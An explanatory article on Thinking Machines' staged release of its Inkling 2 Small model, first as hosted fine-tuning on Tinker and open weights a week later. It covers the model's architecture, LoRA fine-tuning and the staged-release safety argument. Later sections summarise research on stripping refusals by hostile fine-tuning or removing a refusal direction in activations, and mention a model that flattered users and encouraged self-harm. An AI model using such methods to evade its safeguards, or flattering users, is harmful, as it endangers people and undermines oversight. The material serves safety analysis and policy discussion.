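# Thinking Machines' release of Inkling 2 Small: hosted fine-tuning first, open weights a week later

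## What did Thinking Machines release in November 2026, and in what order?

On 5 November 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released its new language model, Inkling 2 Small, on Tinker, its paid service for fine-tuning and running models on the company's computers. It promised to publish the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) the following week, after outside safety testing. It published them around 12 November, and anyone can now download, run and change the model.

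Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Investors including Nvidia put $2 billion into its seed round that year at a $12 billion valuation, before the company had released a model or product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Axios described the company's strategy as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest model than about having one they can customize. The best-known AI laboratories instead compete to sell access to the strongest general model.

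Thinking Machines launched its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. In the launch post, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customisation. The company already had Tinker, a service for adapting models, before it had a model of its own.

### Weights, and the ways to get at them

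A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text. IBM describes the weights as "the numerical settings an AI model learns during training". The program is usually public or easy to rewrite, so nearly all the value lies in the weights. Anyone with a copy of them can change the model and run it on their own hardware for as long as they like. The developer cannot recall the copy or monitor how its holder uses it.

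A company can sell access to a model without giving customers a copy of it. With hosted access, the user sends text over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and send back only the output. Most people use chatbots this way. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, change the price or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, usually from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private.

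Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on one's own data or tasks. An insurer, for instance, could train a model on ten thousand old claims and the decisions its staff reached, so that the model handles new claims by the firm's rules without a long list of instructions each time. Training changes a model's weights or adds to them, but hosted fine-tuning does not require the insurer to hold those weights. The insurer sends its examples to the provider, whose computers do the training, and the base model (the model the customer starts from) stays with the provider.

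A fine-tuning run on Tinker normally produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that the service trains while the base model's weights stay fixed. The saved result of a run is called a checkpoint. An adapter adjusts one particular base model and is useless without it, which shaped the terms of the November launch.

### The model and its family

Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters but uses 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) because it has a mixture-of-experts design.

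A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them in turn as a list of numbers. In the older, dense design, every layer applies all its weights to every token. In a mixture of experts, most of a layer's weights are in separate blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the blocks a subject, and any specialisation develops during training.

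Junghwan Park (2026) compared Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling 2 Small with the source code of the company's Tinker examples in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, a post on the forum of Korean PyTorch users. According to the post, the model has 48 layers and uses 8 of its 384 experts, or about 2%, for each token. The share of active parameters is closer to 3% because some parts of such a model run for every token, whichever experts the router picks.

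The active parameter count largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and therefore the model's speed and price. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may send the next token to any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. RigBase's *Inkling 2 Small VRAM & GPU requirements*, a page that collects speed measurements from people's own machines, puts the official files at about 393 gigabytes. They would be larger if the company hadn't trained the model in NVFP4, an Nvidia format that stores each number in four bits instead of the 16 that were long standard. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so few people can run Inkling 2 Small at home, although anyone may download it.

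Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small is large even by the standard of the company's first generation, which had two models. Inkling, released on 15 July 2026, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Axios reported that the last phase of training also used data generated by other developers' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Inkling-Small followed on 30 July with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presented it as comparable in performance to Inkling at about a quarter of the size.

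Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small. "Small" refers to its place in the second generation, which the company described as a ladder of models of different sizes, with more to come soon. One of these, Inkling 2 Mini, came out on 20 November. It has roughly 26 billion parameters and 3 billion active. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) introduced it as a model for people's own machines.

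Inkling 2 Small accepts only text and images, while Inkling and Inkling-Small also accept audio. The new model has a vision encoder, a separate component of 292 million parameters that turns images into a form the rest of the model can use. The earlier models had no such encoder and took in patches of the image almost directly. Park noted that the company gave no reason for the redesign. The company also changed the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, without mentioning the change in either the launch post or the model card. For Korean text, Park counted about 31% more tokens than with Inkling-Small, so users who pay by the token can't simply carry over cost estimates from the older model.

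All three models accept up to a million tokens of input and output at a time. Inkling 2 Small is far ahead of its predecessor, Inkling-Small, in general ability. It scored 31 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index, 18 points higher than the older model.

### Two training runs

In its launch post, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab credited the gain to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run". Staff members said that pre-training took 68 hours and that reinforcement learning (RL) then ran through 17 million practice attempts in nine days.

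Pre-training is the first and broadest phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of material. It gives the model wide knowledge and fluent language but little skill at completing tasks. Reinforcement learning adds more of that skill. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

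The tasks for Inkling 2 Small included hundreds of thousands of long coding jobs, which the model had to do inside several agent programs that let it read files, run commands and act on the results. Automatic tests are usually used to grade coding tasks, but bad code can pass them. For many tasks, the company therefore added a second grader, an AI agent that assessed both the model's approach and whether the code worked.

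Seventeen million attempts in nine days is an average of about 22 a second. If each attempt lasted ten minutes on average, about 13,000 would have been under way at any moment. The company has not published an average duration, and long coding jobs may well take longer. The number of distinct tasks was presumably much lower than 17 million, since in reinforcement learning a model normally tries the same task many times and learns from the difference between better and worse attempts.

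The two runs took just under twelve days in total. That excludes data preparation, trial runs and testing, so it doesn't measure how long the company needed to make the model. Thinking Machines later held back the weights for a week, more than twice as long as the pre-training run took.

### Fledge-Alpha, the launch and the published weights

Some outsiders used the model before it had its public name. Thinking Machines tested early checkpoints, or snapshots of the unfinished model, on OpenCode, a coding agent that works with models from many developers. The checkpoints appeared there as Fledge-Alpha, a code name that didn't identify the company. The company said it wanted to see how the model performed "on coding tasks in the real world". OpenCode's users had basic hosted access, meaning they could give the model work and get results back.

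Thinking Machines Lab formally launched Inkling 2 Small on Thursday, 5 November, writing that it would "initially be available through Tinker, with closed weights". Anyone with an account could chat with it on the Tinker Playground, and customers could fine-tune it and generate text with it from their own programs. They couldn't download their fine-tuned checkpoints until "the release of Inkling 2 Small's weights". Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published the same day, listed it as "launching as a proprietary model", with weights to come.

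Thinking Machines wrote that it intended to release the full weights under an Apache 2.0 licence "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming". Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work, provided that they pass on the licence text and certain notices. Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a model behave harmfully. By stating only an intention, the company left itself room to change its mind. It made the release conditional on completing the testing but did not specify in that statement what result the model had to reach.

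This order was new for the company, at least for a formal launch. It had put Inkling's weights on Hugging Face the day it announced the model. Inkling-Small's release was closer to the November one. The company showed a preview on 15 July, said the weights would follow after testing, and released them with the finished model fifteen days later. With Inkling 2 Small, it let paying customers use and fine-tune the finished model before it released the weights. In the launch post, the company referred readers to its earlier essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, for the reasoning.

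The company announced the weights on about 12 November, again a Thursday and within the week it had promised. Other records narrow down the date but don't settle it. Park looked for the weights on Hugging Face on 7 November and found none. *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price-comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed a public Hugging Face repository for the model under the Apache 2.0 licence by 05:10 UTC on 13 November, still the evening of the 12th in California. RigBase, citing the company's model card, gives the same licence, which is the one the company had promised.

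Two sources give other dates. RigBase says the Hugging Face repository was created on 4 November, the day before the launch. This is consistent with the other dates, because a developer can create a private repository and make it public later. ModelIndex.ai gives 9 November as the release date, without explanation. That may be the date of a preparatory step, such as an upload, but this is a guess. ModelIndex.ai added the model to its catalogue on 13 November, and the same page recorded only 12 downloads. Download counters can lag, so the number is weak evidence, but it fits a repository that had been public for hours better than one public for four days.

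Other companies began to offer the model at almost the same time. At launch Thinking Machines had spoken of reaching other platforms "in the coming weeks", according to the software directory TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), but it took only about a week. In that snapshot from the early hours of 13 November, ModelIndex.ai already listed prices for the model from five hosts besides Tinker: PrimeIntellect, Cloudflare, Modal, Nebius and Together. Before serving the model, a host has to load the weights onto its own machines and adapt its software to the model's design. The five hosts did this within hours, or at most a few days, of publication, which suggests that some had prepared in advance.

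Individuals then began running the model on their own hardware, and by 24 November RigBase had collected 13 speed measurements from them. One person ran it on a single Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 32 tokens a second. Another used two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers and a version compressed to about 199 gigabytes, half the size of the official files. Volunteers made and shared such versions by altering the weights, which the licence permits but which nobody outside the company could have done two weeks earlier.

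The table sets out what the public could do at each stage.

| Stage | Run the model | Fine-tune it | Download a checkpoint | Download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 November: early versions on OpenCode | OpenCode users, under the name Fledge-Alpha | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |
| 5 November to about 12 November: Tinker only | Tinker users | Tinker customers | Not offered | Not offered |
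| From about 12 November: weights public | Tinker users, customers of other hosts, anyone with enough hardware | Tinker customers, anyone with enough hardware | Tinker customers | Anyone |

The last two columns changed together because the company had linked them in the launch post. A Tinker checkpoint is normally an adapter, which is a set of changes to a base model. A customer who had downloaded one on 6 November could not have run it independently, because only Thinking Machines could run the base model.

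## What could Tinker customers do while the weights were closed?

From 5 November to about 12 November, Tinker customers had close control over training their own versions of Inkling 2 Small, but they could train and run them only on Thinking Machines' computers.

Tinker was thirteen months old by then. Thinking Machines launched it in private beta on 1 October 2025 as its first commercial product, with more than half a dozen open models from other developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety lab Redwood Research used it for theorem proving, chemistry and multi-agent reinforcement learning, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. The company made Tinker generally available on 12 December, according to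 SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

### The customer's loop and the company's hardware

Training a large model takes many GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Someone has to split the model across them, keep them in step and recover when one fails. On Tinker the company does this. The customer writes a short Python program, which runs on an ordinary computer and calls Tinker's functions over the internet. The documentation page, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, describes the main ones:

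- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradients. A gradient tells the training procedure how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the model's error.
- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the weights.
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
- `save_state` stores the run so that the customer can resume it later.

Tinker customers can train a different model by changing one string in their program, the model's name. A firm that already had a working program for a Qwen model, for example, could try Inkling 2 Small on launch day with little new code.

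Several other companies fine-tune models on a customer's data but keep control of the training loop, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Tinker's customers write the loop themselves, so they decide which examples the model sees and when, how to measure its error, and when to stop.

The insurer with ten thousand old claims, for example, could do a supervised run, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Its program first requests a new LoRA adapter on Inkling 2 Small from Tinker, then converts each claim and the staff's decision into tokens. It gives the claim tokens a weight of zero and the decision tokens a weight of one, so that the model learns to write decisions and not claims.

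The program sends a batch of, say, 100 examples to `forward_backward` and asks for the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error here. For each token of the decision, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.2 when *p* is 0.8. Tinker computes the gradients, and the program calls `optim_step`, which makes the correct tokens slightly more probable. After 100 updates, the model has seen every claim once. The insurer can then test the model on claims it held back and decide whether to continue training.

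In July, Thinking Machines had the first Inkling write and run a small job to fine-tune itself, and published the log. The goal was a version that never used the letter "e", so the scoring function gave an answer 10 points if it contained no "e" and 0 otherwise. The company says training took 96 updates and the whole job, including an evaluation, took about 27 minutes.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which the customer can grade answers but has no example answers for the model to copy. Suppose the insurer wants the model to work out the correct payout on a claim. The program calls `sample` to get eight attempts at one claim and grades them on the insurer's own machine, giving 1 for the right amount and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are right, the average grade is 0.25. The program subtracts this average from each grade, so a right attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong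 one gets −0.25. It sends the attempts back through `forward_backward` with these advantages, and `optim_step` makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. Then the program samples again from the updated model.

A simple objective for such a run, which Thinking Machines used in its own experiments, is

Σₜ (p_learner / p_sampler) × Advₜ

The sum runs over the tokens *t* of an attempt, and Advₜ is the advantage. The fraction compares the token's probability under the weights being trained with its probability under the weights that generated it. These probabilities can differ because the sampling copy lags behind or rounds its numbers differently, and the fraction corrects for that. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim. The starting model must therefore succeed at least occasionally, which is one reason to want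 a strong base model.

Customers can also supply their own loss function. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, the reference page for these functions, describes a version of `forward_backward` that passes the tokens' log-probabilities to the customer's program, which uses them to compute the loss on the customer's machine. A research group can therefore try a training method that Thinking Machines hasn't implemented, without having the model's weights.

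### What LoRA changes

All this training takes place in the LoRA adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix multiplies a list of numbers coming into it and so produces a new list. Full fine-tuning may change every number in every matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix *W* alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

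The fine-tuned model in effect uses the matrix *W′*. *A* and *B* are two much thinner matrices, and training changes only them. If *W* turns a list of *n* numbers into a list of *m*, then *A* turns the *n* numbers into only *r*, and *B* turns those *r* into *m*. The whole correction must therefore pass through a bottleneck of width *r*, called the rank. The constant α sets the correction's strength. Dividing α by *r* keeps the best learning rate (the size of the update steps) roughly the same whatever rank the customer picks. At the start, *A* holds random numbers and *B* holds zeros, so their product is zero and the model is identical to the base model.

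For example, a 6,144 by 6,144 matrix holds 6,144 × 6,144 = 37,748,736 numbers. At a rank of 32, *A* and *B* each hold 32 × 6,144 = 196,608, for a total of 393,216, or about 1% of the original. These dimensions may not match Inkling 2 Small's.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Full fine-tuning of a square matrix with *N* rows takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token: one pass forward, one to carry the error back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradients of the matrix itself. LoRA keeps the first two passes but replaces the third with a small calculation for *A* and *B*, so the total is 2*N*² + 6*Nr*. In the example, that is about 68% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

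LoRA helps most with memory, because a training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it trains. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey of the method by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune it from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, with only 37.7 million trainable parameters.

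The method also suits a shared service. Because training doesn't change *W*, one copy of the base model can serve many customers at once, each with a separate adapter. Adapters are small enough to store and move easily. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 502*, a rank-16 adapter for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters takes up 146 megabytes, while the model itself would take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

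### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Tinker offers only LoRA, so its customers need to know how much they give up by not using full fine-tuning. Two days before the beta began, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports experiments on Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for every setting. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate would put one method at a disadvantage.

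In supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and performed as well in the end, but only with adapters on all the layers. Adapters mattered most on the layers that hold most of the parameters, which in a mixture-of-experts model are the experts. Many earlier users had followed the original LoRA paper and adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Adapting only those layers worked worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

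LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. The company's post gives a rough way to estimate the limit. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a text takes at most about 1 bit per token. If the insurer's ten thousand decisions average 200 tokens each, they contain at most about 2 million bits. The example adapter for a single matrix could hold almost 800,000 bits, so adapters for three matrices would be enough, and a large model has hundreds. Teaching a model a new language from billions of tokens could exceed the adapter's capacity. Very large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

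In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues had expected this because an attempt that gets a single grade provides only about one bit of information, however long it is. One of their runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, so the adapter had to absorb roughly 320,000 bits, and even at rank 1 it had 3 million parameters.

The company sells LoRA training, so tests by others carry more weight here, and they mostly agree with its findings. *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, by the group mlsquare, repeated both kinds of experiment on a small scale, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning when data was limited, and its best learning rate was again about ten times higher. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, trained on a clinical note-taking task with up to 30,000 long examples.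 Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning throughout, while those of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind at the largest dataset size, as the capacity argument predicts.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a classifier of unsafe prompts. The first comparison was inconclusive. After the experimenters chose a suitable learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07% over 15 runs each, which is practically equivalent. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for long reasoning tasks, reports that an adapter of rank 128 reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The shortfall is less than one of the test's 30 problems. The same paper cites a larger gap, 13%, for supervised training at large scale.

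None of these experiments used Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines compared it with five other models in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and wrote in *What's new*, the Tinker changelog, that it learned faster and reached a higher final score than the earlier Inklings. This helps customers choose a base model but doesn't show how much full fine-tuning would have added over LoRA. The other evidence suggests it would have added very little for the insurer's kind of task, so LoRA was probably not what limited customers during the week the weights were closed.

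### Why the checkpoints had to stay on Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* lists three ways to save a training run. The first saves everything needed to resume training. The second saves a version for generating text, which the customer can chat with in the Playground or connect to software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's interfaces. The third exports the weights for download. Under the launch terms, Inkling 2 Small customers could not export weights until the base model's weights came out. They could still fine-tune the model on 6 November and use the result in a product the same day, as long as the product sent its requests to Tinker.

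For the other models on Tinker, downloading is routine. A customer who has trained an adapter on a Qwen model can export it and fetch the Qwen weights from Hugging Face. The customer can then attach the adapter to the base model at runtime, which lets one base model serve many adapters, or merge the two permanently by adding (α/r)BA to every matrix *W*, which produces an ordinary model with no separate adapter.

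Both require *W*. The merging tool in Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* first downloads the base model from Hugging Face, but Inkling 2 Small's weights were not public that week. Customers also could not use the adapter with another model, even one with matrices of the same size, because training had fitted the adapter's corrections to Inkling 2 Small's matrices.

The ban on downloads therefore took away little that customers could have used at the time. From an exported adapter, they could have worked out the dimensions of the base model's matrices, since *A* and *B* have to fit them, but not the weights. Customers also kept their work, because Tinker stores a checkpoint until its owner deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the owner has set. They could train in the first week and export the result in the second.

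Inkling 2 Small was probably the first model that Tinker offered with closed weights. Tinker began as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, and its documentation still describes it that way. In mid-November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed models from Nvidia, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all named in the format Hugging Face uses for public repositories. The list included OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models but none of its commercial ones. Thinking Machines' own earlier models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, each arrived on Tinker the day their weights were released. The conclusion that Inkling 2 Small was the first is an inference from the catalogue and launch dates, which would not show an unannounced trial with selected customers.

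### Between a chatbot and a download

With ordinary hosted access, a customer can influence a model only through its input. The insurer could put its rules and a few sample decisions into every request, but the model's weights would stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the model's behavior, including in ways that are hard to put into instructions. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary access and open weights that "captures most of the benefits of openness" while the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. It also acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary access does.

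| | Plain hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning on Tinker | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on one's own data, with one's own loss function | No | Yes, through an adapter | Yes |
| Retrain all the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Examine and alter the model's internals | No | No | Yes |
| Work offline | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the model if the provider withdraws it | No | No | Yes |

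Whether "most of the benefits" is fair depends on the customer. Few could use full retraining. Li and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters, or about 9.5 terabytes for Inkling 2 Small, which is about 24 times the size of the published files. A customer with that much hardware could train the model on far more text than an adapter can absorb, but the insurer would gain almost nothing from full retraining.

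The wait limited safety researchers more. When a model processes text, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, and much research on how models work consists of reading them or changing them while the model runs. Tinker's training functions return results such as losses and log-probabilities, but not activations. The company's own essay gives an example of research this rules out. Researchers discovered that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can depend on a single direction in its activations, and that removing this direction removes the refusals. They could discover this only because they had open weights. For a week, nobody outside the company could look for the same weakness in Inkling 2 Small without special access.

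Offline use matters most to organisations that are not allowed to send their data to another company, such as some hospitals and government agencies. Tinker customers must send their training examples to Thinking Machines' computers, as well as every later request they make to the finished model. In mid-November Tinker also limited Inkling 2 Small to either 64,000 or 256,000 tokens at a time, though the model can handle a million.

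The last row of the table describes a real possibility, because Thinking Machines regularly retires models from Tinker. It withdrew 19 on 12 June 2026. Customers who had downloaded their adapters could keep using them elsewhere because the base models were public. If the company had withdrawn Inkling 2 Small while its weights were closed, every adapter trained on it would have stopped working.

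## Why did the company put hosted fine-tuning before open weights?

In the launch post, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that it was "following the approach we outlined" in its July essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The essay came out on 31 July 2026, the day after Inkling-Small, and Inkling 2 Small was the next Inkling model. The essay argued that a developer should widen access to a model in steps and look at the evidence before each one, because the last step, publishing the weights, can't be undone. The order also suited the company's business, since no rival could host the model that week, but the safety argument is worth considering separately.

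### The step nobody can undo

The company wants to publish weights. It argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their models directly. Every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and open weights let others inspect and revise them. The company fears that without strong open models, a few laboratories would have most of the expertise in training and running AI.

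Thinking Machines' main worry is misuse, and its main example is computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks on them without human guidance. The same skill can help defenders find and repair flaws or help attackers break in before the repairs arrive. Thinking Machines doesn't claim to know which side would gain more if anyone could download such a model, and concludes from this uncertainty that developers should not publish weights indiscriminately.

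A mistake with published weights is also much harder to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

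Thinking Machines therefore wants a developer to answer two questions before it publishes weights.

One question is whether the model is safe. The developer should find out which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get it to do them, and what happens once someone removes the guardrails, the measures that limit what users can make a model do. The last point matters most for open weights, because models are trained to refuse harmful requests and further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences against such tampering withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. The developer has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and test what the model can do without them.

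The other question is whether the world around the model, which the company calls "the ecosystem", is ready. A model that finds flaws in old server software can do a lot of damage while most operators run the unpatched version, and much less once they have patched it. A developer could therefore hold back a model now and reasonably publish the same weights later.

Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but anyone who gets access could also misuse them. The company therefore gives people access gradually, starting with those who can contribute most to defence. It says the stages must move quickly because lessons from one model become less useful as newer models overtake it.

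### Who gets access, and what for

The essay describes five levels of access:

- **Early hosted access for defenders.** Security teams use the model to find weaknesses and repair them before others can exploit them. The company's example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Software companies already do something similar when a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives them time to fix it.
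- **Fine-tuning for vetted defenders.** Defenders can train the model into a protective tool. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models into classifiers that check content against a written safety policy.
- **Access to the internals for vetted safety researchers.** Researchers with the weights can study why safeguards fail, which the company compares to crash-testing cars. They have found, for example, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Someone who gets a model past a refusal's opening words has therefore got past much of the safeguard.
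- **Monitored access for the public.** The developer watches how a large, mixed group of people uses the model and looks for kinds of misuse that could grow once it gives up control.
- **Open weights.** The developer gives up control for good.

According to the company's essay, a developer should pick "the most open option the evidence supports" at each point, which may mean skipping one of these levels or stopping at one. The essay says explicitly that the levels do not automatically end in open weights.

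### Why hosted fine-tuning sits in the middle

Fine-tuning gives a customer more power to do harm than plain hosted access does. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current protective training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training without noticing when fine-tuning on harmless data, and that standard tests often miss the change. An insurer that trains a model on old claims might end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

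Thinking Machines argues that the risk still stays below that of open weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

The company can monitor whatever customers send to Tinker. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, customers let the company access their datasets as needed to provide the service and comply with the law. But in reinforcement learning, Tinker receives the model's attempts and some numbers, not the customer's grading rule. A person or program would have to read the attempts to tell whether a customer is rewarding secure code or working break-ins. The July essay gives no details of how closely the company monitors what customers send.

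The strongest argument for offering hosted fine-tuning first is that the provider can keep guardrails in place. Customers can train away a model's own refusals, but they can't remove a separate filter that checks requests and answers on the provider's side. Once the weights are open, anyone running the model can leave that filter out.

Thinking Machines could stop future use by closing an account or taking the model off Tinker, but it could not take back an attack program that a customer had already generated. After the weights are released, the company has only legal tools, such as the conditions of use in its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

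Casper and colleagues review several other proposed middle stages. A developer could split a model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on a server. The two machines must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. A developer could also tie the weights to special secure hardware, which few users own. Or it could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Inkling 2 Small is thousands of times larger. Hosted fine-tuning works at that scale, and Thinking Machines already sold it.

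### The research case for releasing in stages

The July essay is part of a line of work that rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Casper and colleagues argue that gradual access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses, study possible harms, and change its safeguards or release plan while it still can. They treat fine-tuning services as one possible step toward open weights.

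Unlike Thinking Machines, which lists guardrails among the advantages of hosted fine-tuning, they think a developer that plans to publish the weights will usually not want to restrict the data people train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. If the service rejects harmful datasets, the developer learns how people behave under restrictions that will soon disappear. They add that without restrictions, malicious users have little reason to disguise their data, which makes them easier to observe. Tighter guardrails prevent more harm during the hosted stage but reveal less about what will happen after the weights are released, so a provider has to trade one aim against the other.

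Announcing the release date in advance weakens the method further. Someone planning serious misuse of Inkling 2 Small had little reason to train it on Tinker, where the company could monitor them, when the company had said it intended to release the weights the following week. Casper and colleagues may be right that such a person wouldn't bother to disguise the data, but that person might not use Tinker at all. Monitoring during that week would have been better at catching careless misuse and unexpected behaviour in ordinary customers' models.

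The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also recommends staged deployment, along with "know your customer" checks that let a provider grant access selectively. Its researchers' best guess is that two other measures matter more: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and audits by people with full access to the model. The institute and outside partners found that filtering could be over ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, and suggest that the details of the method matter.

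Auditors with full access can fine-tune a model into its most harmful form and measure the result, which can inform the decision to publish in ways that a week of ordinary customer traffic probably can't. If the institute's ranking is right, the outside testing of Inkling 2 Small mattered more than the Tinker stage that ran alongside it, and the Tinker stage mainly let customers use the model while the testers worked.

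Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treat staged release as a question of governance. They want developers to base a model's openness on demonstrated safety rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. They found no commonly adopted standard for that decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Outsiders also cannot check whether a company follows its own framework or whether the framework works.

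### How the November launch compares with the framework

Two days after the launch, Park wrote on the Korean PyTorch forum and interpreted the new release order as an application of the July essay. The order broadly matches the essay, because the company gave people hosted access first and waited for outside testing before it published the weights, but the details fit less well.

The public got access to fine-tuning immediately. In the essay, the company proposed fine-tuning for *vetted* defenders, meaning people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. Tinker had no such restriction. Thinking Machines Lab wrote "Everybody can use Tinker now" when it dropped the waiting list in December 2025, and it offered Inkling 2 Small there without announcing a narrower group. Opening an account does not amount to vetting, and there is no public sign that security teams got a head start. The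 earlier trial on OpenCode tested the model's coding.

The company could answer that it went directly to monitored public access, which its framework allows if the evidence supports it. That is a fair reading of the essay, which places services like Tinker between plain hosted access and open weights and doesn't reserve them for vetted users. But going directly to public access means the November release contained little of what the essay proposed for preparing defenders.

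Customers also started training before the outside testers had finished. With Inkling, four outside organisations had access for testing before the launch. The principle that "each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it" seems to require the evidence before customers get access.

A better reply for the company is that the two steps need different amounts of evidence. If a tester had found a serious problem on 8 November, the company could have added a filter or withdrawn the model from Tinker that day. It could not have done either with published weights. It is reasonable to open a hosted service after internal tests and wait for outside tests before releasing the weights, which cannot be undone, provided customers could do little harm in the meantime.

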